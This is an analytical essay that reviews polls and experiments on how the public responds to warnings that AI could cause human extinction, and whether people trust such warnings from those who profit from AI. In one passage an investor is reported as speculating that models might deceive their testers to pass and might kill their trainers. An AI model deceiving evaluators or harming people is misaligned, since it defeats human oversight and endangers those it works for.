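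Ratings of six of the seven present harms rose when people read about extinction, and the only statistically significant change was an increase. If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, these ratings should have fallen. Perhaps reading about extinction makes AI seem more powerful, and therefore more capable of lesser harms too.

The exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger June experiment the rating rose slightly, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. That implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. Even a fall of 0.2 points would be small on a ten-point scale.

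The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants rated the potential impact of existential dangers and present harms about equally, though job losses can hardly matter as much as the end of humanity. They may have given high ratings to anything serious, or given extinction a lower rating because they thought it unlikely. Ratings this coarse could miss a real change in priorities. The ratings for capability and likelihood make more sense, and participants rated present harms well above existential ones on both.

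Hoes later described the result more cautiously than in the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. On the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding but objects to her calling the long-term fears "sci-fi doom". Her wording makes the result a little more credible, since someone who sees those fears that way had no obvious reason to want to show that extinction warnings don't distract from present problems.

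### Newspapers, legislators and research money

The experiments measured how people felt about each harm just after reading some headlines, and a person can rate every harm highly. But editors and research funders have to choose between harms, because front-page space and budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

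Critics who make the distraction argument are often concerned with institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks their reasoning into steps, one of which is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper questions whether the talk is the cause. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made people worry about extinction. But the paper also grants that technology executives who oppose regulation while proposing to regulate themselves could distract from current harms. An experiment that shows people headlines cannot test these claims, because investment and lobbying do not depend on what one reader thinks after reading five headlines.

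*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on US state legislators. In late 2021, the researchers and a think tank sent each of about 7,300 legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. All the emails invited the legislators to a webinar.

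Legislators who were emailed a story were 30% more likely to engage than those in the control group, as measured by clicks and by webinar sign-ups and attendance. Expert information had about the same effect. None of the emails was about extinction, but the same method could test whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Researchers could send such a warning to half the legislators, later offer all of them a briefing on biased software, and count how many from each half opened it. Unlike a rating out of ten, this would show what legislators do with their limited time.

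### Warnings about nearer harms

A warning can worry people without moving them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, therefore asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. A message scored above zero if people picked it as the most compelling more often than they picked it as the least compelling.

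Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, but it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24 in the breakdown by Trippenbach and colleagues. This contradicts their abstract, where they write that it did worst "across all demographics".

This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from saying that everything matters, as they could in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But as with the ranking polls, a warning of extinction could rank last and still persuade many people who saw it alone. No one had to sign a petition either, so the survey measured only what people thought would persuade them.

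Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could write on a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, did so badly that the theme's average fell below zero. A poorly chosen message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. All of them write as campaigners who believe the danger of extinction is real. They want to mobilise people over jobs and children, and hope the resulting rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, will also make a catastrophe less likely. Although they have no motive to belittle extinction risk, they have a campaign strategy to defend.

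### Why extinction may be a poor message

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three barriers to campaigning on extinction. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding more firmly to their existing beliefs. On this account, a message as stark as "everyone dies" would get attention but soon be dismissed.

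Another barrier is a poor intuition for exponential growth. If something doubles every year, it is 1,024 times as large after ten years. Someone who saw it double in the first year and expected it to grow by the same amount each year would predict only 11 times. People who expect linear growth will find it unrealistic that AI could improve itself and pass human ability within a few years.

The last barrier is that nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover. People remember information better and engage with it more when they can connect it to their own lives, as any parent can with news of a child's death. Trippenbach and colleagues note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, amid news of suicides linked to chatbots.

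They acknowledge that they inferred all three explanations from research on other subjects, and their own results fit the first one badly. In their focus groups, people discussing children repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots. Messages about children did well even though the subject reminded people of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also scored higher than messages about inequality.

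Poor intuition for exponential growth can't fully explain people's responses to these warnings, because people can understand a trend and still doubt that it will continue. In Field's survey of AI experts, one respondent complained that a text on AI risk extrapolated naively from a graph. The respondent added that, by the same logic, Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would eventually produce impossibly small transistors.

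The explanation that people lack a reference point has better support, from focus groups described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). The first script about catastrophe mentioned Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants treated the danger as conjecture. For the second round, Engagious replaced the names with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, a real event though not one participants had experienced themselves, and found the new script considerably more persuasive. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The comparison was not randomised, and the script changed in two ways at once, so the improvement may have come from adding the story or from removing the three names.

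### Whether the polls of September 2026 count against this

Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction warnings, and saw no strong evidence that concern was growing. Both claims look weaker now. YouGov found that concern among liberals rose 19 points between 2023 and September 2026, which could not have happened if most people shut the subject out. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* also reports awareness rising faster after the summer of 2026. The organisation wants more people to know about the danger, so it isn't neutral, but its earlier findings were much less encouraging for its cause.

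The high totals in the September polls are weaker evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues, who already knew of polls in which about 60% of respondents were concerned. They mainly argued that this concern did not turn into pressure on governments. As they would have predicted, voters in October 2026 still ranked AI far below the economy as a priority. The news that autumn also combined warnings with real incidents, so even a clear rise in concern would not show that warnings of extinction work by themselves. Repeating the October 2025 test with the same 18 messages would show whether extinction has moved up from last place.

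### A public talk at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied people who had much longer to consider the arguments. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing might be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

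About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

The participants were already very worried before the talk. Their median estimate of the risk was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023, though only the participants were asked to assume unimpeded development. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

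The median probability moved up one range, to 60–80%. Each range is 20 points wide, and a few people near the middle can move the median from one to the next. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Had heard or read about the arguments before | People | Went up | Did not change | Went down | Mean change in points |
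|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people, so it means very little. Surprisingly, familiarity made no clear difference to people's estimates before the talk. But those who knew little about the arguments had still chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, so they were probably more worried than most people who know little about AI.

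Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. There was no control group, and everyone knew the organisers were repeating the questions to see whether the evening had changed their minds. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early or skip the second, the result overstates the effect. The two researchers were also the speaker and the moderator.

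Earlier studies with the same weakness found a similar change in people who started out much less worried. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes 500 American and Dutch people who estimated the chance of extinction from AI before and after seeing one article or video about it. Their mean estimate rose 6.8 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%, compared with a rise of 6.4 points at Harvard. The study did not measure how long the change lasted, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

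### Who gives the warning

According to Axios, many people read Hubinger's September 2026 post as either a blunder or "fear marketing" by a company about to sell shares to the public. They might have reacted differently to the same words from someone with nothing to sell. To find out, researchers would have to keep the warning the same and change the speaker. No published experiment on extinction warnings appears to have done this, though several studies come close.

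Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* compared seven real media items in April 2023, each shown to 50 Americans. After an article from The Economist, 52% of readers ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time. The figure was around 30% for two items from Fox News. Fewer participants trusted Fox News, so the organisation concluded that reputable outlets are more effective. But the items also differed in other ways. One item from Time magazine raised the mean estimate of extinction risk by 11 points, while another raised it by about 4. Trust in the magazine can't explain that difference, but chance might, because only 50 people saw each item.

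In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson tested whether telling people that experts are worried is enough to raise their concern. He split 100 people into four groups of 25 and gave each group a different text. One text reported experts' concerns. The other three explained the danger, one through AI's literal pursuit of goals, one through an analogy about superintelligence, and one through a story in which people gradually lose control. Participants then rated how the text had changed their concern, from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned).

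The story scored highest, at 1.88, and the experts' warnings came second, at 1.52, although they took much less time to read. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance in such small groups. Wilson had no control group, and a fifth of his participants were friends and family. Asking people how a text has changed them also encourages them to report a change.

In the survey of AI experts mentioned above, Field randomly assigned respondents texts by different kinds of author. Three were by the academic Stuart Russell, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and the technologist Bill Joy, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but none had a statistically significant effect on their views. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, and each author made a different argument, so Field could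 not have separated the author's influence from the argument's.

The cleanest test of whether the messenger matters is about AI and the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a message from a scientist or a journalist that AI was good or bad for the environment, or to read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

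| Message | Change when a scientist gave it | Change when a journalist gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI is bad for the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of a message strongly affected people's responses, but its source made a detectable difference to only one of the many outcomes they measured, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. Negative messages also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general.

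*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on 1,601 Americans. People who learned that AI had written a message were persuaded by it as much as people who did not. Together, these experiments suggest that readers pay more attention to a message's content than to its source.

That may not be true of warnings about extinction. The journalists in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment were reporting scientists' findings, so the two sources were not very different, and neither had anything obvious to gain, whereas an AI executive does. Readers might believe an executive's warning more because it seems to go against the executive's own interests, or they might take it as a boast about how powerful the product is. A professor might not be much more credible than an executive, since ScienceBlog's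 *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that people are more suspicious of AI scientists than of scientists in general. Another experiment, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, randomly varied whether technology companies or governments would draw up proposed rules for AI. That can show who people want to write the rules, but not whose warnings they believe.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

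A better experiment would use the same short warning of extinction and change only the speaker. One group would read it attributed to the chief executive of an AI company, another to an investor with shares in the company, a third to a professor with no stake in it, and a fourth to a former employee who had given up shares to leave. A fifth group would read the warning without learning who wrote it, and a sixth would read nothing about AI. Describing the speakers by role would work better than naming them, because many people already have strong opinions about Musk or Altman.

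The number of people needed in each group depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If about half of respondents are concerned about extinction, the usual formula for detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,568

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Six groups would need about 9,400 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments.

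Researchers could also tell half of each group what the speaker stands to gain or lose. This would show whether people distrust executives in general or only when they think about the money, though detecting a 5-point difference between the halves would take twice as many people. Afterwards, participants would say how likely they thought extinction was and by when, rank AI against other political issues, and have the chance to sign a real petition. Asking them again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

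The same speakers should also tell another group of participants that extinction is very unlikely. An executive has an obvious financial motive to reassure people. If participants discounted the executive's reassurance but believed the warning, they would be judging the motive behind each message, whereas if they discounted both, they would be distrusting the executive regardless of the message.

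## Whether people trust warnings from those who profit from AI

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and most also worry that AI could threaten human survival. The distrust doesn't seem to reduce the worry. In a 2023 survey that measured both, people who trusted AI companies less tended to see more danger in AI. People who profit from AI have a conflict of interest when they talk about its dangers, because they gain or lose money if the public believes them. That is a good reason to give their warnings less weight, but not to conclude that AI is safe.

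### Trust in AI companies and their leaders

In a late September 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. 3% said a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, and 45% none at all. Quinnipiac did not specify what kind of trust, and a person could believe that Amodei is telling the truth about the danger without trusting him to handle it.

Most of the same respondents wanted what Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier. Given four options for what US companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. That totals 77%, and 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The overlap must be at least 51% (77 + 74 − 100), so about half of Americans or more agreed with an AI executive's main request while distrusting AI executives.

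Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, reported a more specific question. Between May and July 2023, a survey of 1,099 US adults asked whether they trusted the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits". The researchers scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, which gave a mean of 3.19 and a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the answers are) of 2.40. Those two numbers are enough to work out the percentages:

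share "no" − share "yes" = (4 − 3.19) / 3 = 0.27

share "no" + share "yes" = (2.40² + 0.81²) / 9 = 0.71

Even in 2023, only 22% of Americans said that AI companies put safety first, while about 49% said they did not and 29% were not sure.

The survey also asked whether people trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. Bullock and colleagues report a mean of 4.84, which would mean people were fairly trusting, but this is probably a copying error. The figure is identical to the one for a question about government, and it doesn't fit the average they give for their three questions about companies. That average implies a mean of about 3.4 for this question, which would mean "no" answers exceeded "yes" answers by about 20 percentage points.

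Respondents had low trust in both companies and governments as part of the system around AI, rating them 3.42 and 3.09 respectively on a scale from 1 to 7. Many people who doubt an executive's warning may doubt it just as much when a government minister repeats it.

### Whether distrust weakens the warning or adds to the worry

Low trust and high worry may coexist for two reasons. Distrust may make the warnings less effective, in which case people would be even more afraid if they believed the executives. Or distrust may be part of the worry, because a dangerous technology is more frightening when the people controlling it seem careless or greedy.

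Quinnipiac's totals don't show whether distrustful people are more likely to be worried. With 73% concerned about human survival and 74% distrustful, about 54% would be both even if the two attitudes were unrelated (0.73 × 0.74). Finding out requires comparing individual respondents' answers to the two questions.

Bullock and colleagues compared people's trust in AI companies with the risk they saw in AI. They measured perceived risk by averaging answers to four questions: whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, and whether it might harm the respondent, people in the US and future generations. Its correlation with trust was −0.39, where −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions. Squaring the correlation gives 0.15, so differences in trust account for about 15% of the differences in perceived risk. That link is modest by most standards, but it is stronger than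 any link between worry about AI and age, income or politics in the Clearer Thinking survey.

The correlation suggests that distrust is part of the worry, because it should have been in the opposite direction if distrust mainly made people dismiss the danger. Distrust could still have led people to discount the danger, since distrustful people might have been even more worried if they had believed the executives. In addition, most of the perceived-risk measure concerns harms less severe than extinction. People who trusted AI companies also tended to trust governments (a correlation of 0.68), so some of the pattern may come from a general tendency to trust or distrust institutions.

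The survey found a similar pattern in people's views on policy. Among people with similar characteristics and similar levels of other kinds of trust, those who trusted the companies more were less keen to slow AI down. When Bullock and colleagues also compared people who saw the same amount of risk, this association shrank by roughly half, and the one for banning advanced AI disappeared. Distrust may make people see more risk and therefore want restrictions, or people who already fear AI may come to distrust whoever is building it. The results are consistent with either explanation, and a single survey can't show which came first.

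People's stated reasons for rejecting a warning can also reveal distrust. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans on Prolific whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and why. Two researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed by reason, allowing more than one reason per comment.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
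|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |
| AI has no physical body | 1% |

The list does not include suspicion of the people giving the warning. Only about ten respondents called the idea science fiction. The most common objection was to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and respondents who raised it disputed the ranking but did not necessarily deny the danger.

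This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statement names no signatories. Respondents who did not know that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it had no reason to bring up those leaders' motives. The sample was also young, with an average age of 34, and the researchers warned that people often invent reasons for an opinion after forming it. Still, people who saw the claim without names attached gave plenty of other reasons to reject it, so some of the people who call the warnings marketing would probably have rejected them anyway.

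### Greg Jensen's warning

On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Greg Jensen said on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast that AI could wipe out humanity. Jensen shares responsibility for investments at Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds. He was also one of the first investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA* (2026).

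McIntyre (2026), in *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People*, quoted Jensen as saying that if you believe people can create an intelligence smarter than themselves that will pursue its own goals, "the rest follows logically". This claim is conditional, and he gave no probability. It also leaves out a step, because a smarter system with its own goals threatens everyone only if those goals conflict with human survival and nobody can correct them in time. Jensen seems to have seen that gap, since he added that if a deadly process began, the people who created it might be able to stop it.

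The fullest account of the interview is the Chinese-language *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (东方财富网, 2026). Jensen compared the moment to February 2020, when the coronavirus was spreading and most governments had yet to act. He thought history suggested that people would do nothing about AI until it started killing people, and that this was bound to happen. He saw the Hugging Face break-in as an early sign of how AI might get out of control. He said models might deceive their testers to pass, and an extremely frustrated one might decide that killing the people who train it was another solution.

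Jensen was confident that AI would kill people, but much more tentative about extinction. Most of the disagreement is about whether an AI that kills its trainers would go on to kill everyone. Headlines about the interview tended to conflate AI killing people with AI causing extinction.

In his 30 years at Bridgewater, Jensen has pushed the firm towards algorithmic trading, and he runs its internal AI laboratory. He told the podcast that the firm's human investors still outperformed its AI but that the gap was closing. In two and a half years, he said, AI had almost caught up with a system for capturing human intuition that Bridgewater had taken decades to build, and within a few more years it might clearly beat all of the firm's investors together. This experience makes him well informed about how fast AI is improving at finance, but not an expert on whether anyone can align a superintelligence.

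He wanted governments to slow the industry down, hold developers liable for crimes their programs commit, and tax machine labour. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) reported that by October, Bridgewater was putting proposals to politicians of both parties in Washington. They included a 35% tax on AI use, which the firm thought could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. Companies controlling more than about 5% of American or global AI computing capacity would be supervised more closely, as the largest banks are, and regulators would regularly interview laboratory staff about safety.

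The proposals could both hurt and help Jensen's finances. The tax and the supervision would cost AI companies money, and Bridgewater acknowledged that it would be subject to the rules. But the firm also wanted the government to spend the tax revenue on shares in leading AI companies and give those shares to citizens. A buyer with hundreds of billions of dollars would tend to push up the share price, benefiting anyone who already owned some. Critics asked whether the plan would amount to further public support for the industry.

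### What an investor's trades can show

One might try to judge whether Jensen meant what he said by looking at Bridgewater's own investments. McIntyre reported that the firm was making huge investments in AI. But according to 中国证券报's *伯克希尔、桥水，最新调仓，什么信号？* (2026), between the end of June and the end of September, the quarter when Jensen gave his warning, it cut its holdings of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, by about 30%, Amazon by 52%, Alphabet (Google's parent company) by 65% and Microsoft by 69%.

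Bridgewater stayed invested in AI despite these sales. Nvidia was still its largest holding in any single company, at $614 million, or nearly 3% of its US-listed portfolio. The firm roughly doubled its holdings of Meta, the memory-chip maker Micron and Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio's Bridgewater Associates Drastically Cuts Mag 7 Holdings in Q3* (2026) highlighted a 21,000% increase in Bridgewater's stake in SanDisk, another memory-chip maker. The firm also cut its two largest holdings, both funds that track the whole US market, by 36% and 50%, so part of the selling was not specific to AI.

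The quarterly figures don't show whether the sales came before or after the podcast, and they leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet publicly traded. More fundamentally, trades are a poor test of sincerity because shares pay out only if somebody is alive to spend the money. An investor who gives extinction a 20% chance has to choose assets based on the other 80%, and in many of those futures AI companies do very well. Selling would not make the investor any safer either. So someone can buy AI shares and sincerely fear that AI will kill everyone, and heavy selling would reflect expectations about profits more than beliefs about extinction.

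Early investors in OpenAI and Anthropic helped pay for the technology Jensen now fears, and this moral complaint is stronger than the charge of insincerity. He might answer that the companies would have found the money elsewhere, but any investor in a popular company could say the same.

Jensen's earlier remarks to investors fit poorly with the idea that he was talking up his holdings. Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026) summarises a call he gave on 28 July, six weeks before Coxon's posts. He argued that more capable models brought greater safety risks and strengthened the case for regulation. He also warned that the leading laboratories faced cheaper competitors, problems with adoption and a looming shortage of capital. An investor trying to raise the price of OpenAI shares would have little reason to say that OpenAI might run short of money.

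### Other investors

Reports about rich people who fear AI often group together people with quite different fears. On the day of Jensen's interview, 东方财富网 set his remarks beside those of Paul Tudor Jones, a billionaire investor who found the arrival of AI ominous and compared it to waiting for a category 6 hurricane. The comparison conveys alarm but doesn't imply extinction, since people survive hurricanes.

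*Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio* (Pringle, 2026) opened by contrasting people who foresee a jobs boom with people who foresee the end of humanity, and reported that Dalio, the founder of Bridgewater, thought both optimists and pessimists were correct. However, the dangers he described were a stock market bubble with "devastating effects on many people" and a widening gap between rich and poor. Those dangers are serious, and a financier is well placed to judge them, but nothing he said in the interview supports the claim that AI could kill everyone.

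Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, publicly disagrees that AI will cause extinction, but he still thinks it is dangerous. He told NBC in September 2026 that people with ill intent could use the latest AI tools to drive events that "cause a billion deaths", though he thought it would be pretty hard to kill 100% of humanity, according to The News International's *AI won't wipe out humanity, Bill Gates says* (2026). A billion deaths would be about one person in eight, the worst catastrophe in recorded history. His view is consistent with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which he signed in 2023, but the article's headline makes him sound much less worried than he is.

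Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has worried about extinction for longer than most investors. He invested in Anthropic and also funds research on the risk. He helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause in 2023. His case shows how hard it is to separate people who profit from AI from those who warn about it. Much of the work he funds supports slowing down the companies he has a stake in, so his donations are unlikely to be a way of advertising his investment, as a cynic might suspect.

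These men are too few to represent investors in general, but Jensen and Tallinn show that someone can have a financial stake in AI companies and still publicly ask governments to restrain those companies.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a seller's claims about how powerful its technology is. Saying that a chatbot could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which is what the seller would like customers to think. When the seller gives the warning, critics suspect that it is deliberate advertising.

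Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". A month after his resignation, Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market flotations at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio argued that companies worth that much need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could destroy civilisation. He suggested that a technology capable of that would also seem capable of routine office work.

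The charge concerns several audiences, and the evidence for it differs for each. It is fairly weak for customers. Serazio himself studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies that spend heavily on advertising apparently expect convenience to sell better than danger. The mechanism has some support, since headlines about extinction in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment also made people rate AI as more capable of lesser harms. But people can believe a product is dangerous without wanting to buy it, and Hoes and Gilardi did not ask participants whether they would.

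The argument is more plausible when applied to investors. A fund that believes AI could soon outperform people at everything may want to own some of it at almost any price. But Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, wrote that Coxon's resignation had set off a "global panic", and linked the phrase to a report that AI warnings had pushed down Nasdaq futures, which are bets on the price of American technology shares. If the warnings were meant to make the shares more attractive, the report suggests they initially had the opposite effect. However, the fall is weak evidence of what a private investor will pay for Anthropic months later, and other news may have contributed to it.

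Governments are the remaining audience for these warnings. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accused AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Hidden Forces' *Will AI Really Kill Us All?* (2026), a podcast with the technologists Harper Reed and John Borthwick, raised the same danger.

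Safety rules can work this way because many of their costs do not depend on a company's size. Suppose every developer of advanced AI had to pay $10 million a year for outside audits. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to close. The large company might happily pay for audits to lose a competitor. A practical way to judge a proposal is therefore to see whom it would burden. A rule that applies only to companies with a large share of the world's computing capacity, like the one Bridgewater suggested, would fall on the market leaders and spare the start-up. A licence that everyone needs before training a model would burden the start-up more than the market leaders.

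Serazio added that the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it. This makes his claim fairer to Coxon but harder to refute. If warnings count as advertising even when they are sincere or come from people who have left the industry, calling them advertising doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe them.

### Replies to the charge

If talk of extinction were good for business, the people with the most to gain should talk about it most. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this in December 2024 by reviewing technology executives' public statements for Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*. He found that Musk was the only current head of a technology giant to say explicitly that AI could wipe out humanity. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it.

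| Person | Position at the time | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast (2023) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
| Jeff Bezos | Founder, Amazon | AI more likely to save people than to destroy them (2023) |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | Had never worried about it, and compared AI to a microwave oven (2023) |
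| Tim Cook | Chief executive, Apple | Called for regulation but did not answer the question about extinction (2023) |
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive, Google | AI an "existential" risk, by which he meant very many people harmed or killed (2023) |

Huang's company had grown in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years without the help of warnings from him. Zuckerberg seems to have thought such warnings were harmful. Lovely cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which says that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

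Lovely also found that the heads of the leading laboratories had warned less as their companies grew. In 2015, while co-founding OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world". By late 2023 he was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and a 2024 essay he wrote on AI's future did not mention extinction. Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits the same autumn. This change would be surprising if the warnings had been a sales technique, because both men had more to sell by then.

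Later events have weakened that part of the reply. In September 2026 Amodei issued his strongest warning yet and Altman endorsed the call to slow down, while their companies were considering selling shares to the public. The change could reflect that summer's break-ins, the prospect of share sales, or both. Lovely's evidence about the technology giants doesn't depend on those two men, but it also predates the events that made extinction a mainstream subject.

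Lovely points to how companies responded to proposed regulation. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta fought SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. The governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition is good evidence against the simplest version of the capture argument, in which companies frighten politicians into regulating AI and would welcome any rules. It is weaker evidence against the version in which companies want to write the rules themselves, because such companies would also fight a bill written by someone else.

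One of Lovely's readers gave a more complicated account. Citing a paper on open-source AI, the reader noted that two businesses close to Microsoft had lobbied in seemingly different directions. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, wanted exemptions for open-source models, while OpenAI wanted to keep models above a certain level of capability closed. Each position suited the company that took it. On this view, executives say different things about extinction because each says whatever suits the way their firm makes money.

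*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, objects to judging the danger of AI by whether those who warn about it profit. It argues that an executive's motives have no bearing on how a very intelligent machine would behave, so anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has to examine the technology.

They add that people without a commercial motive were giving the same warning before the companies existed. Before OpenAI was founded, they told Altman and Musk that starting it seemed foolish, and before Amodei joined the company, they advised him against scaling up AI systems. More recently, respected academics, members of Congress and the late Pope have expressed concern. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15%. She spent much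 of her time in office in conflict with technology companies and had no obvious wish to advertise for them.

Warnings from people who don't work for AI companies greatly weaken the idea that the industry invented the danger to sell a product. They do not prove that the danger is real, since disinterested people can be wrong, and some of them may have picked up the idea from the industry. People without a corporate salary can also have something at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and Soares runs an institute whose purpose depends on the danger being serious. Those interests are the same kind as a company's interest in a trillion-dollar flotation, though much smaller.

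Yudkowsky and Soares are right that motives can't settle a question about machines. But their advice is hard to follow for people who can't judge the technical arguments and have to decide whom to believe. Such people need a way to give a warning less weight without dismissing it.

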